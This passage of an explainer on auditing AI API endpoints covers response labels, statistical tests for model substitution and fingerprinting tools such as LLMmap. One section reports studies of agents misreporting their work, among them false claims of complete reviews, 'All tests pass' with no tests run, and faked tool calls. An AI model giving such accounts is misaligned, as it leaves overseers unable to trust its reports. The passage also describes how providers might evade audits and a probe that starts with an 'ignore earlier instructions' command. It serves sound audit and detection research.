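
An auditor with a reference copy of the model can learn more from such answers by putting the same questions to the copy and the endpoint. If "I am Claude" appears in 30 of 100 replies from the reference copy and 31 of 100 from the endpoint, the endpoint's replies are no evidence of substitution. If it appears in none of the reference copy's replies, the endpoint's 31 need an explanation. This comparison matters for Kimi because Anthropic alleges both training on Claude's outputs and forwarding of requests to Claude, and either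 could produce the reply "I am Claude".

### What do the labels prove?

Programs that call a model receive several labels along with the text, and many companies store these labels using tracing software, which records each step of a request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for these records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the model the customer requested and the model that produced the response separately, with the examples "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the response.

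A provider may offer a model under a short name and a longer, dated one. The short name is an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. The longer name refers to a dated snapshot, which the provider promises not to change. When a provider moves an alias, a different model answers the same request. This isn't substitution if the provider has told customers that the alias moves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, avoided such changes in their research by calling "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001" rather than an alias.

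A dated name makes the provider's claim more precise, but not easier to verify. Cai and colleagues point out that any proprietary model's name is only an alias for a set of weights. To trust the name, a customer would need proof that the same weights load every time, which requires the trusted hardware discussed later.

| Label | Who supplies it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | The customer's software | What the customer asked for |
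| Response model | The provider or reseller | Which model it claims answered |
| Backend fingerprint | The provider | That it reports a change in its serving setup |
| Token counts | Usually the provider | How much text it claims to have processed |
| Response identifier | The provider or reseller | Which of its records to ask about |
| Provider name | The customer's tracing software | Which company's message format the software expects |
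| Server address | The customer's software or an intermediary | Where the request went first, or where the intermediary says it went next |

OpenTelemetry's rules require the response field to hold the exact name of the model used. The customer's software cannot enforce this, because it can only copy the name it receives. If a request passes through a reseller, the reseller can also change the name before the customer sees it. A response labelled with the declared model therefore shows only which model the seller claims to have used.

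The provider-name label can be wrong even when everyone is honest. OpenTelemetry describes it as the tracing software's best knowledge, which "may differ from the actual model provider". Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* requires software that follows them to write "openai" in this field, so a log may contain "openai" for a request that went to another company.

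The server address seems more reliable when it is the one the customer's machine connected to, since the machine needs that address to make the connection. But if a request goes through an intermediary, OpenTelemetry's conventions call for recording the address behind the intermediary when it is available, and the customer normally has to rely on the intermediary to report that address correctly. Anyone using these logs to trace data needs to know which address the software recorded.

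A backend fingerprint is a short code that identifies the provider's serving configuration. OpenAI introduced one in 2023, called "system_fingerprint", to help developers understand why repeated requests gave different answers. The provider reports this code itself, whereas the fingerprints in the shadow API study come from the model's behaviour. A new code means the provider has reported a change, but an unchanged code proves little, because a dishonest provider could keep sending the old one.

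Token counts normally come from the provider too, since OpenTelemetry tells tracing software to use the provider's total where there is one. Different model families often split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the counts may reveal a substitution. A provider could hide it by recounting the text with the declared model's tokeniser and reporting that number instead.

### Do agents report their own actions accurately?

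An agent's account of its work is easier to check than a model's name, because the harness usually logs each tool the agent uses. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' accounts with these logs for 12 recent models. They gave agents sets of files to review, such as a billing service's code to check for security problems, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The study counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

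By this generous standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. About two thirds of the misleading reports falsely claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the missed files. Rates for individual models ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review overlooked 58 percent of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that covered every file.

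Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates don't apply to all work by agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. On average, the final report mentioned only 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most of the omissions are ordinary summarising. But if a report doesn't mention a website, a customer can't infer that the agent never contacted one.

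Some of the reports also included claims that the logs didn't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests, and another claimed to have uploaded changes when its log contained no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model to match claims with logs, and it found 35.3 percent of the claims unsupported. But the model agreed poorly with their own reading and tended to favour the agent, so they can't say how common such claims are. They also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. An agent that planned to use a local file but downloaded one might leave the download out of its report.

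An agent may also be unaware of what its commands cause to run. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied module shadowing, in which a planted file has the same name as a software library and the computer runs it instead. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of these, but mentioned it in only 13 of the final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. A program can load a file without showing the agent anything, so these denials may have been mistakes rather than lies.

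Research agents, which search the web and write reports with links, can cite sites they never contacted. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) checked how many of the cited pages the agents had opened. OpenAI's Luna and Sol opened between 9 and 30 percent, depending on the model and the set of questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4 percent. The agents took most citations from search results, so for those they had contacted a search service rather than the sites they listed. Google's Gemini Deep Research returned no record of its browsing, so its citations could not be checked this way.

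*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 10.7 percent of the web addresses cited by two research agents, including one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had never existed, compared with 4.8 percent for eight simpler models with web search.

Asking for a more formal report may not help. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), an agent filled in a structured record of its work while writing its answer. The record largely repeated the answer's prose, although this was a single case study. Training hasn't solved the problem either. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained models to admit failure after finding that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

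Logs that the agent can't alter are better evidence than reports. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Even an accurate harness log stops at the request to the model, so it can't show whether that request was forwarded.

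### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are most useful for catching accidents, because somebody who has made a mistake has no reason to hide it. If a reseller's configuration sends requests to the wrong model, the response field may contain that model's name. The Codex user who found "gpt-5.2" in his logs discovered the rerouting this way. Customers can automate the check by comparing the requested and returned names on every call, using a list of the snapshots that each alias may point to. This takes almost no effort, and a mismatch is a good reason to contact the provider.

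Self-reports also put a claim on record that later evidence can contradict, provided the claim is specific. A provider that promises only "a Llama model" can serve almost any size or precision without breaking its promise, but a test could disprove a claim to serve a dated version at 16-bit precision. A customer should get the specific claim in writing, along with a list of the outside services that receive her data, and keep both with the response identifiers and times of her requests. Before opening the network log, she can also ask an agent to list every site it contacted. If the log contains an address missing from the list, she has found an undeclared call, though she still has to work out whether the agent, the harness or some other program made it.

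## Do the answers match the declared model?

An auditor who can't rely on names and labels can compare an endpoint's answers with those of a reference copy of the declared model. If the endpoint runs that model with the same settings, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. A two-sample test checks whether they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.

### How a two-sample test works

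The auditor picks some prompts, collects several answers to each from the endpoint and the reference copy, and calculates the distance between the two sets. She then pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and recalculates the distance. She repeats this a thousand times to see what distances arise by chance alone. If the original distance is larger than 95 percent of these, she concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference copy, accepting a false positive rate of 5 percent.

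Gao and colleagues brought this method to language models and called it model equality testing. They measure distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether answers resemble others in their own set more than they resemble answers in the other set. For resemblance they recommend the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

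k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Here 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ} equals one if the tokens at position i match and zero if they don't. Write A(P, Q) for the average of k when one answer comes from distribution P and the other, independently, from Q. The squared discrepancy between the declared model D and the endpoint E is then

MMD²(D, E) = A(D, D) + A(E, E) − 2 · A(D, E).

If D and E are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

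Suppose a prompt calls for a colour and an animal, and each word is one token. The reference copy returns "red fox", "red cat" and "blue fox". The endpoint returns "green dog", "green fox" and "green dog".

- The three pairs of reference answers share 1, 1 and 0 words, an average of 2/3.
- The three pairs of endpoint answers share 1, 2 and 1 words, an average of 4/3.
- The nine pairs across the two sets share 2 words in total, an average of 2/9.

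The estimated squared discrepancy is 2/3 + 4/3 − 2 · 2/9 = 14/9, or about 1.56. Six answers can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and the real division has the largest discrepancy of the ten. The next largest is 1. The p-value is the share of divisions at least as extreme as the real one, which here is one in ten, or 10 percent. The auditor therefore can't conclude at the 5 percent level that the answers come from different models, and she needs more answers.

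The Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so two models that match on those frequencies can combine the tokens differently and still have a discrepancy of zero. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels without this weakness, but the Hamming kernel worked better in practice. One of the alternatives counts only answers that match exactly, and a small sample of long answers may contain no exact matches.

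### Power, and a survey of Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models whose differences they knew. They asked each model to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia, in five languages, in at most 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised or watermarked copies (watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text to mark it as machine-made). It was much weaker against 16-bit copies than against 8-bit and 4-bit ones. It detected entirely different models nearly every time, although its power fell to about 75 percent for some pairs within the Llama family.

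The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They ran each test ten times and counted a difference only if at least half the runs found one. Besides the Wikipedia task, they gave the two smaller models coding problems and general instructions. Eleven endpoints failed at least one task.

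| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The failures don't show that anyone swapped models. Perplexity's endpoints failed every task, but the published samples suggest that its answers were less varied than they should have been. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews with horror film-makers, its Llama-3 8B gave the same publisher and year, "St. Martin's Press, 1988", in all three published samples, while the reference copy's details varied. A wrongly applied temperature could produce this just as well as a different model. Passing the test doesn't prove much about precision either, since Together had disclosed that it used quantisation and still passed everything. (One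 of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

The survey is now two years old, so it is weak evidence of how these companies serve models today. A customer could repeat it cheaply, since the most expensive audit of one endpoint on one task cost less than a dollar.

### Why mixing hides a substitute

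The test loses much of its power when a substitute answers only some requests, because every difference between the endpoint and the declared model shrinks in proportion to the substitution rate ρ. With S for the substitute's distribution, the squared discrepancy becomes

MMD²(D, E) = ρ² · MMD²(D, S).

Even when the provider always serves the declared model, random error makes the estimate vary around zero by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of answers from each side. The auditor can detect substitution only when ρ² · MMD²(D, S) is large enough compared with 1/N, so the required N grows as 1/ρ². If 250 answers are enough to catch a provider who substitutes every time, catching one who substitutes 10 percent of the time takes about 100 times as many, or 25,000. At a rate of 5 percent, it takes about 100,000. The auditor might still be able to afford the queries,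 but collecting even 25,000 answers from 25 prompts means sending each prompt a thousand times, which the provider would easily notice.

Cai and colleagues found the same weakness by experiment. They mixed answers from the original Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B with answers from 8-bit copies. (In this experiment, unlike in their formula, p is the copy's share, so it equals ρ.) When the 8-bit copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false positive rate, so it flagged dishonest providers no more often than honest ones. This matches the formula, in which a 20 percent rate leaves only 4 percent of the original signal.

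For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found statistical power below 20 percent even when the 8-bit copy answered every query. Gao and colleagues report stronger results for 8-bit copies. This conflict matters because a provider can easily save money by using an 8-bit copy.

An auditor can detect mixtures with fewer requests by looking for individual answers that the declared model would almost never give. If the provider sends a share ρ of requests to the substitute, and a share q of the substitute's answers are of this kind, each request produces one with probability ρ · q. About 3/(ρ · q) requests then give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If ρ is 10 percent and q is 50 percent, 60 requests are enough. The number of requests needed grows as 1/ρ rather than 1/ρ², but only if the declared model hardly ever gives such answers. Otherwise the auditor has to detect a small rise in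 their frequency, and the growth moves back towards 1/ρ².

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test based on this idea. It asks for random digits or strings, because language models are bad at producing them and their biases differ from model to model. At a substitution rate of 30 percent, IRIS had an average power of 85 percent and a false positive rate of 1.7 percent, though only on pairs of models whose answers differed enough. *SLICE* (2026) uses similar prompts to estimate the substitution rate, with a margin of error that stays valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. On its two prompts, the declared model and the substitute each almost never gave the other's most common replies, so even one reply was strong evidence of which model had answered. In both studies, the researchers simulated the mixing of models themselves.

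### Benchmark scores and exact copies

Many customers would start with a simpler check and compare the endpoint's score on a standard benchmark with the published one. This can expose a much weaker substitute, but it is poor at finding quantised copies. Cai and colleagues ran five models and their 8-bit versions on four benchmarks:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), original and 8-bit | Graduate-level science (GPQA), original and 8-bit |
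|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.8 and 62.3 | 22.6 and 20.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.2 and 77.8 | 29.6 and 33.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.9 and 71.9 | 28.8 and 27.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.2 and 82.0 | 30.1 and 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 and 58.7 | 21.6 and 22.7 |

On the science questions, three of the five quantised copies scored higher than the originals. The knowledge scores are more stable, but the gaps between copies and originals are tiny. An auditor who knew the original Llama-3-8B's score exactly, and treated every question as independent, would need more than 50,000 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of half a point. The largest gap was on a separate mathematics benchmark, where quantisation lowered Llama-3-8B's score from about 20 to 15 but did not lower the larger Llama's.

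A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on it, because scores fall at high temperatures. Scores also don't distinguish between wrong answers, because they count only right ones. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3.1 8B that both solved fewer than 10 percent of the coding problems. Perplexity's version wrote code that didn't work, while a 4-bit copy wrote nonsense such as "simulation!!!!!!!!".

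Training a classifier to tell the original's prose from the copy's doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues gave classifiers 10,000 answers from each version of four models, and the classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy.

In theory, an auditor could remove the randomness by asking for greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. The endpoint and the reference copy should then produce identical text. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts, and the commercial endpoints' outputs never exactly matched the ones they generated themselves. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which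 one is selected. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. An auditor who required exact matches would therefore accuse every provider. A looser rule could miss a substitution, because greedy decoding reveals only the most likely token at each step, and a substitute can share many of these tokens with the declared model while giving the alternatives quite different probabilities.

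### The rank-based test

Model equality testing needs repeated answers to the same prompts, which costs money and looks unusual. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once, so the auditor can use ordinary questions. In their experiments, the questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference copy. She uses the reference copy to score how unexpected each answer is. At every position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, so the most likely token has rank 1 and an unusual one might have rank 500. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

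Next she works out where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73. She breaks ties at random. When both sides run the same model, the endpoint's answer is another draw from the same distribution, so its position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and positions over many prompts should spread out evenly. If they bunch up near 1, the endpoint's answers are often unlikely under the declared model. If they bunch up near 0, its answers are too predictable, perhaps because the temperature is too low.

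The auditor measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n positions sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

The i-th position would be (2i − 1)/(2n) if the positions were evenly spaced, so ω² grows as they move away from even spacing.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with model equality testing at 100 requests per audit. They varied the substitution rate from zero to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over that range. An average near 0.05 means a test detects almost no substitution.

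| Substitute | Rank-based test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test was somewhat better at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit ones. This supports Cai and colleagues' pessimism about small models, although 100 short answers at a temperature of 0.5 provided less information than Gao and colleagues had. Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and the rank-based test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 on these prompts.

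The comparison also revealed a false alarm. The equality test rejected Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the equality test's Hamming kernel compares answers position by position. When the researchers restored the space, the equality test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

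### Honest providers who fail

A hidden system prompt is harder to correct for than a missing space. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt of five small open models, so every rejection was a false positive. They tried a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The equality test rejected 10 of the 15 model-prompt combinations, and the rank-based test rejected 8. The blank space alone made the equality test reject three of the five models.

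Such changes are common. Wang and colleagues compared the token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with their own counts for the same messages, and 44 percent did not fit the model's official format. Some of the endpoints were adding hidden text. In a live audit, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same named model, which its developers attribute to real differences in quantisation and low-level software. If nearly every pair of providers differs, a difference alone is poor evidence of fraud.

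Wang and colleagues' solution is to test a model's actions instead of its prose. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry, and record which one the model picks. A short system prompt changes a model's wording more readily than its preference for a tool. With 20 situations and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of models and wrongly rejected only one of the 15 combinations with altered system prompts. It also accepted all nine OpenAI models that the researchers bought through OpenRouter when compared with OpenAI's own service.

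The test is much less useful when a provider substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests, because the provider could pass and still keep a large part of its savings. An endpoint declared as GPT-4o passed once GPT-4o answered half the requests and GPT-4o-mini answered the rest, and one declared as GPT-5.4 passed even when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60 percent of requests.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* describes a cheaper audit that uses five simple multiple-choice prompts and 250 requests. The audit had high detection rates under full substitution across 240 pairs of models, but it too can reject an endpoint when only the settings have changed, not the model.

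### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to catch a substitute that answers only a few requests while tolerating legitimate changes of settings. The method relies on the two affecting a batch of answers differently. A higher temperature, a penalty on repeated words or an added system prompt tends to make answers throughout the batch slightly more or less probable under the declared model. A substitute that answers one request in ten leaves most of the batch unchanged but adds a few answers that remain improbable at any reasonable temperature.

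The auditor needs the declared model's weights but no log probabilities from the endpoint. She sends 200 different prompts and runs each returned answer through her own copy, which gives the probability of every token in it at a chosen temperature T. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Her copy also gives the average surprisal she should expect at each position and its variance. The answer's score is

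z(T) = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / √(total variance).

A score of 0 means the answer is about as surprising as the declared model's own answers usually are. A score of 3 means it is three standard deviations more surprising.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so she tries 151 values between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch. She then counts the answers that still score above 3.

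Honest endpoints also produce a few odd-looking answers, so the auditor needs to know how many to tolerate. She runs her copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, precisions and system prompts, and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, she finds the count that 95 percent of honest audits stay at or below, then uses the highest count as her threshold. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers in 200. At a substitution rate of 10 percent, about 20 answers in a batch come from the substitute, so roughly a quarter to two fifths of those must look odd before she can flag the endpoint.

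TokenRhythm evaluated the test on 26 ordinary honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. Collecting all 143,955 responses, including those from the substitutes, cost about $30. It used answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and answers of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings. The highest false positive rate among the 26 endpoints was 6.9 percent, and most were below 1 percent. The table gives the test's power with 200 requests.

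| Declared model and substitute | 5% rate, short | 5% rate, long | 10% rate, short | 10% rate, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B: previous release, from another company | 9% | 19% | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B: previous release, from its developer | 11% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 74% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B: Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% | 69% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
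| Gemma-4-31B-it: Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it: Qwen3.8-27B | 54% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

An audit of 200 requests costs at most 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Doubling the requests to 400 raises the power to detect the previous Qwen release, when another company serves it, from 33 to 62 percent on short answers and from 69 to 93 percent on long ones.

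The second row shows that when the developer itself served the previous release, the test almost never detected it in long answers, even at a substitution rate of 25 percent and with 400 requests. The same release was easy to detect at that rate when another company served it. Detection can therefore depend on how a company serves the substitute, and a dishonest provider could experiment until it found settings that evade the test.

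For comparison, TokenRhythm gave the equality test and the rank-based test the same list of legitimate configurations and calibrated them the same way. On short answers, both had zero power at a 10 percent substitution rate. With thresholds high enough to avoid flagging honest providers with unusual settings, the tests could not detect small mixtures. TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently, but the result is consistent with both the mixture formula and the false positives that Wang and colleagues found.

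The test can wrongly flag an honest provider if its list of configurations omits the provider's settings. Without the five configurations that penalise repetition, it would have flagged Qwen's own developer in 27 percent of audits on short answers. One endpoint, whose operator openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

The test is also poor at detecting quantisation. The three 4-bit Qwen endpoints almost never failed it, and the 4-bit Gemma endpoints rarely failed on short answers. A customer who objects to 4-bit weights would need another method. The substitutes' answers came from real endpoints, but TokenRhythm generated the declared model's answers on its own machines and mixed the two at random. No provider in the study was trying to avoid detection.

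### When the provider recognises the audit

All these tests assume that the provider treats an auditor like any other customer. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing with verifiable computation, states this assumption explicitly. If the provider can recognize audit requests, it can use the declared model for those and another model for everyone else, and the tests won't detect the substitution however many requests the auditor sends.

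A provider can recognise some audits by matching benchmark questions against public lists, or by noticing the same 25 prompts arriving ten times each or a customer who asks only for random digits. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* are harder to spot because they send each prompt once and can use ordinary customer questions. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could send the declared model only the prompts on which the substitute's answers would look unusual.

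Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for a substitute model to pass. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools in 48 situations. The small model passed the test in those situations but failed in 12 that it had not seen. An auditor who writes new prompts for every audit can therefore catch a provider that has only trained its substitute on the old ones.

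But new prompts don't help if the provider chooses which model to use based on who the customer is, as DeepSeek allegedly did. The best audit traffic is probably a customer's own, sent from her usual account through her usual software. *API-TAIL* suits this traffic well because it needs only one answer to each prompt and could in principle score answers she has already received. She would have to keep the complete prompts, including everything her software added, and calibrate the test on similar work.

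### When there is no independent reference

An auditor also needs a reference copy she can trust. For an open model, she has to reproduce the official prompt format, since even a blank system message can spoil the comparison. Large models are expensive to run, so customers who use someone else's endpoint to avoid that expense may find it hard to run a reference copy.

For a closed model sold by a reseller, the reference has to be the developer's official endpoint, as it was for Zhang and colleagues. *KBF* (2026), a test built from questions at the limit of a model's knowledge, stores the official answers and later compares the reseller's answers with them. If the official service changes in between, an honest reseller that passes on the new version could fail. Collecting both sets of answers at the same time avoids this. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* don't work for most closed models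 because they need the declared model's probabilities for every token.

An auditor can only compare the official endpoint's answers with answers saved from it earlier. This would reveal a sudden switch to a quantised copy, but not a quantised copy that the developer had served since launch, because the saved answers would have come from the same copy. It would also miss a cheaper model that the developer had used for a constant share of requests since launch.

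## If not the declared model, which one is answering?

An equality test can show that an endpoint differs from the declared model, but it doesn't identify the model that is answering. A customer may want to know which model it is, because if she paid for a large model and got a small one, the name is evidence of how much the provider saved. If the substitute is a closed model such as Claude, the name also suggests which other company has her data.

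An auditor needs only one reference copy of the declared model to reject a declared identity, but to name the actual model she needs a library of answers or fingerprints from every model that might plausibly be behind the endpoint. She compares the endpoint with each entry and picks the closest. Some entry is always the closest, even when the real model isn't in the library, so she also needs a rule for concluding that none of them match, such as a limit on how distant the best match may be.

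### Classifiers trained on ordinary answers

One approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, on thousands of answers from each candidate model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, using 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier assigned 97.1 percent of new answers to the right model.

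Much of the difference is in vocabulary. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". When the researchers shuffled the words of every answer, the classifier was still right 88.9 percent of the time. Paraphrasing the answers with another model lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 91.4 percent. However, the researchers also trained the classifier on paraphrased answers, which an auditor would do only if she suspected that the answers were being paraphrased.

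The classifiers had more difficulty with closely related models.

| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five models from different developers (Sun and colleagues) | 97.1% | 20% |
| Pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes (Sun and colleagues) | 63.1 to 85.5% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 at once (Sun and colleagues) | 59.8% | 25% |
| A model and its 8-bit copy (Cai and colleagues) | 48.7 to 51.7% | 50% |

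Cai and colleagues put classifiers' accuracy at telling apart different sizes of model in the same family at about 80 percent. Classifiers can't recognise quantised copies, so even when one names the right model, the auditor still doesn't know the numerical precision at which it is running.

Unlike tests that pool many answers, a classifier labels each answer separately, so it might expose a mixture of models. If 97 percent accuracy held in a real audit, about 6 of 200 answers from an endpoint serving only the declared model would be labeled as some other model. If the provider forwarded 10 percent of requests to another model in the library, there would be about 19 more such answers, nearly all labeled as that model.

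The classifier in this study had no "none of these" option. To test what happens when the real model is missing, Sun and colleagues left out one model at a time and classified its answers anyway. The classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to GPT-4o when Grok was left out, and 76 percent of DeepSeek's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4 when DeepSeek was left out. An auditor could easily mistake such consistent results for proof of which model was answering.

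### Questions chosen to separate models

Classifiers of this kind need long answers and a lot of training data. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) show in *LLMmap* that eight well-chosen questions can be enough to identify a model. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap in the shadow API study. The tool's method comes from network security, where specialists identify a computer's operating system by sending it unusual messages and examining the replies.

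A good question for identifying a model gets very different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model under different system prompts and temperatures. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates. They started with the question that best identified models by itself, then repeatedly added whichever one improved accuracy most, stopping at eight. The final eight include questions about how to build a bomb, how large the model's training dataset is and who created it, as well as a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. The bomb question works because models phrase their refusals differently.

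Asking a model who created it helps identify the model even when the answer is false. Phi-3-mini, for instance, called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi. This difference helps an auditor tell the two models apart.

*LLMmap* then uses an existing embedding model to convert each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A small neural network combines all eight question-answer pairs into one list of 384 numbers, the signature of the model that answered. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on pairs of signatures, to bring two signatures closer together if they came from the same model under different settings and to push them apart if they came from different models.

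To name an unknown model, the auditor compares its signature u with each stored signature v by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two signatures point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The stored model with the highest similarity is the best match. The auditor can add a new model to the library by storing its signature, without retraining the network.

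Pasquini and colleagues tested the tool on 42 models. They also built a simpler version that chooses from a fixed list and has to be retrained for every new model.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list of 42 models | 95% |
| Match signatures, with the model used in training | 91% |
| Match signatures, with the model added to the library afterwards | 81% |
| Decide whether the model is in the library at all | 82% |

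The third row applies most of the time to an auditor who keeps her library up to date. The last row covers the "none of these" decision. A fixed limit on the distance didn't work because typical distances varied from model to model, so the researchers trained a second classifier on the average, minimum and spread of the distances to all entries. This classifier was still wrong about one time in six.

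These figures allow for hidden system prompts. The researchers wrote or collected 60 of them, trained the tool on half and tested it on the other half, with varied temperatures. They also began some questions with a command to ignore earlier instructions, which raised accuracy by 4 percent for the question about the model's creator. But system prompts can still cause false accusations when an auditor uses the method to check a declared name. Wang and colleagues turned *LLMmap* into a two-sample test and changed only the system prompt, and the test rejected 3 of 15 honest combinations.

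A provider can also interfere with the replies. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced every refusal and every mention of a model's name with a reply from a random other model, identification accuracy fell by more than half. Asking other kinds of question restored most of the lost accuracy. They also found that 30 ordinary requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, could identify a model with about 90 percent accuracy. A provider would struggle to recognise such requests as an audit.

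### Fingerprints from one-word answers

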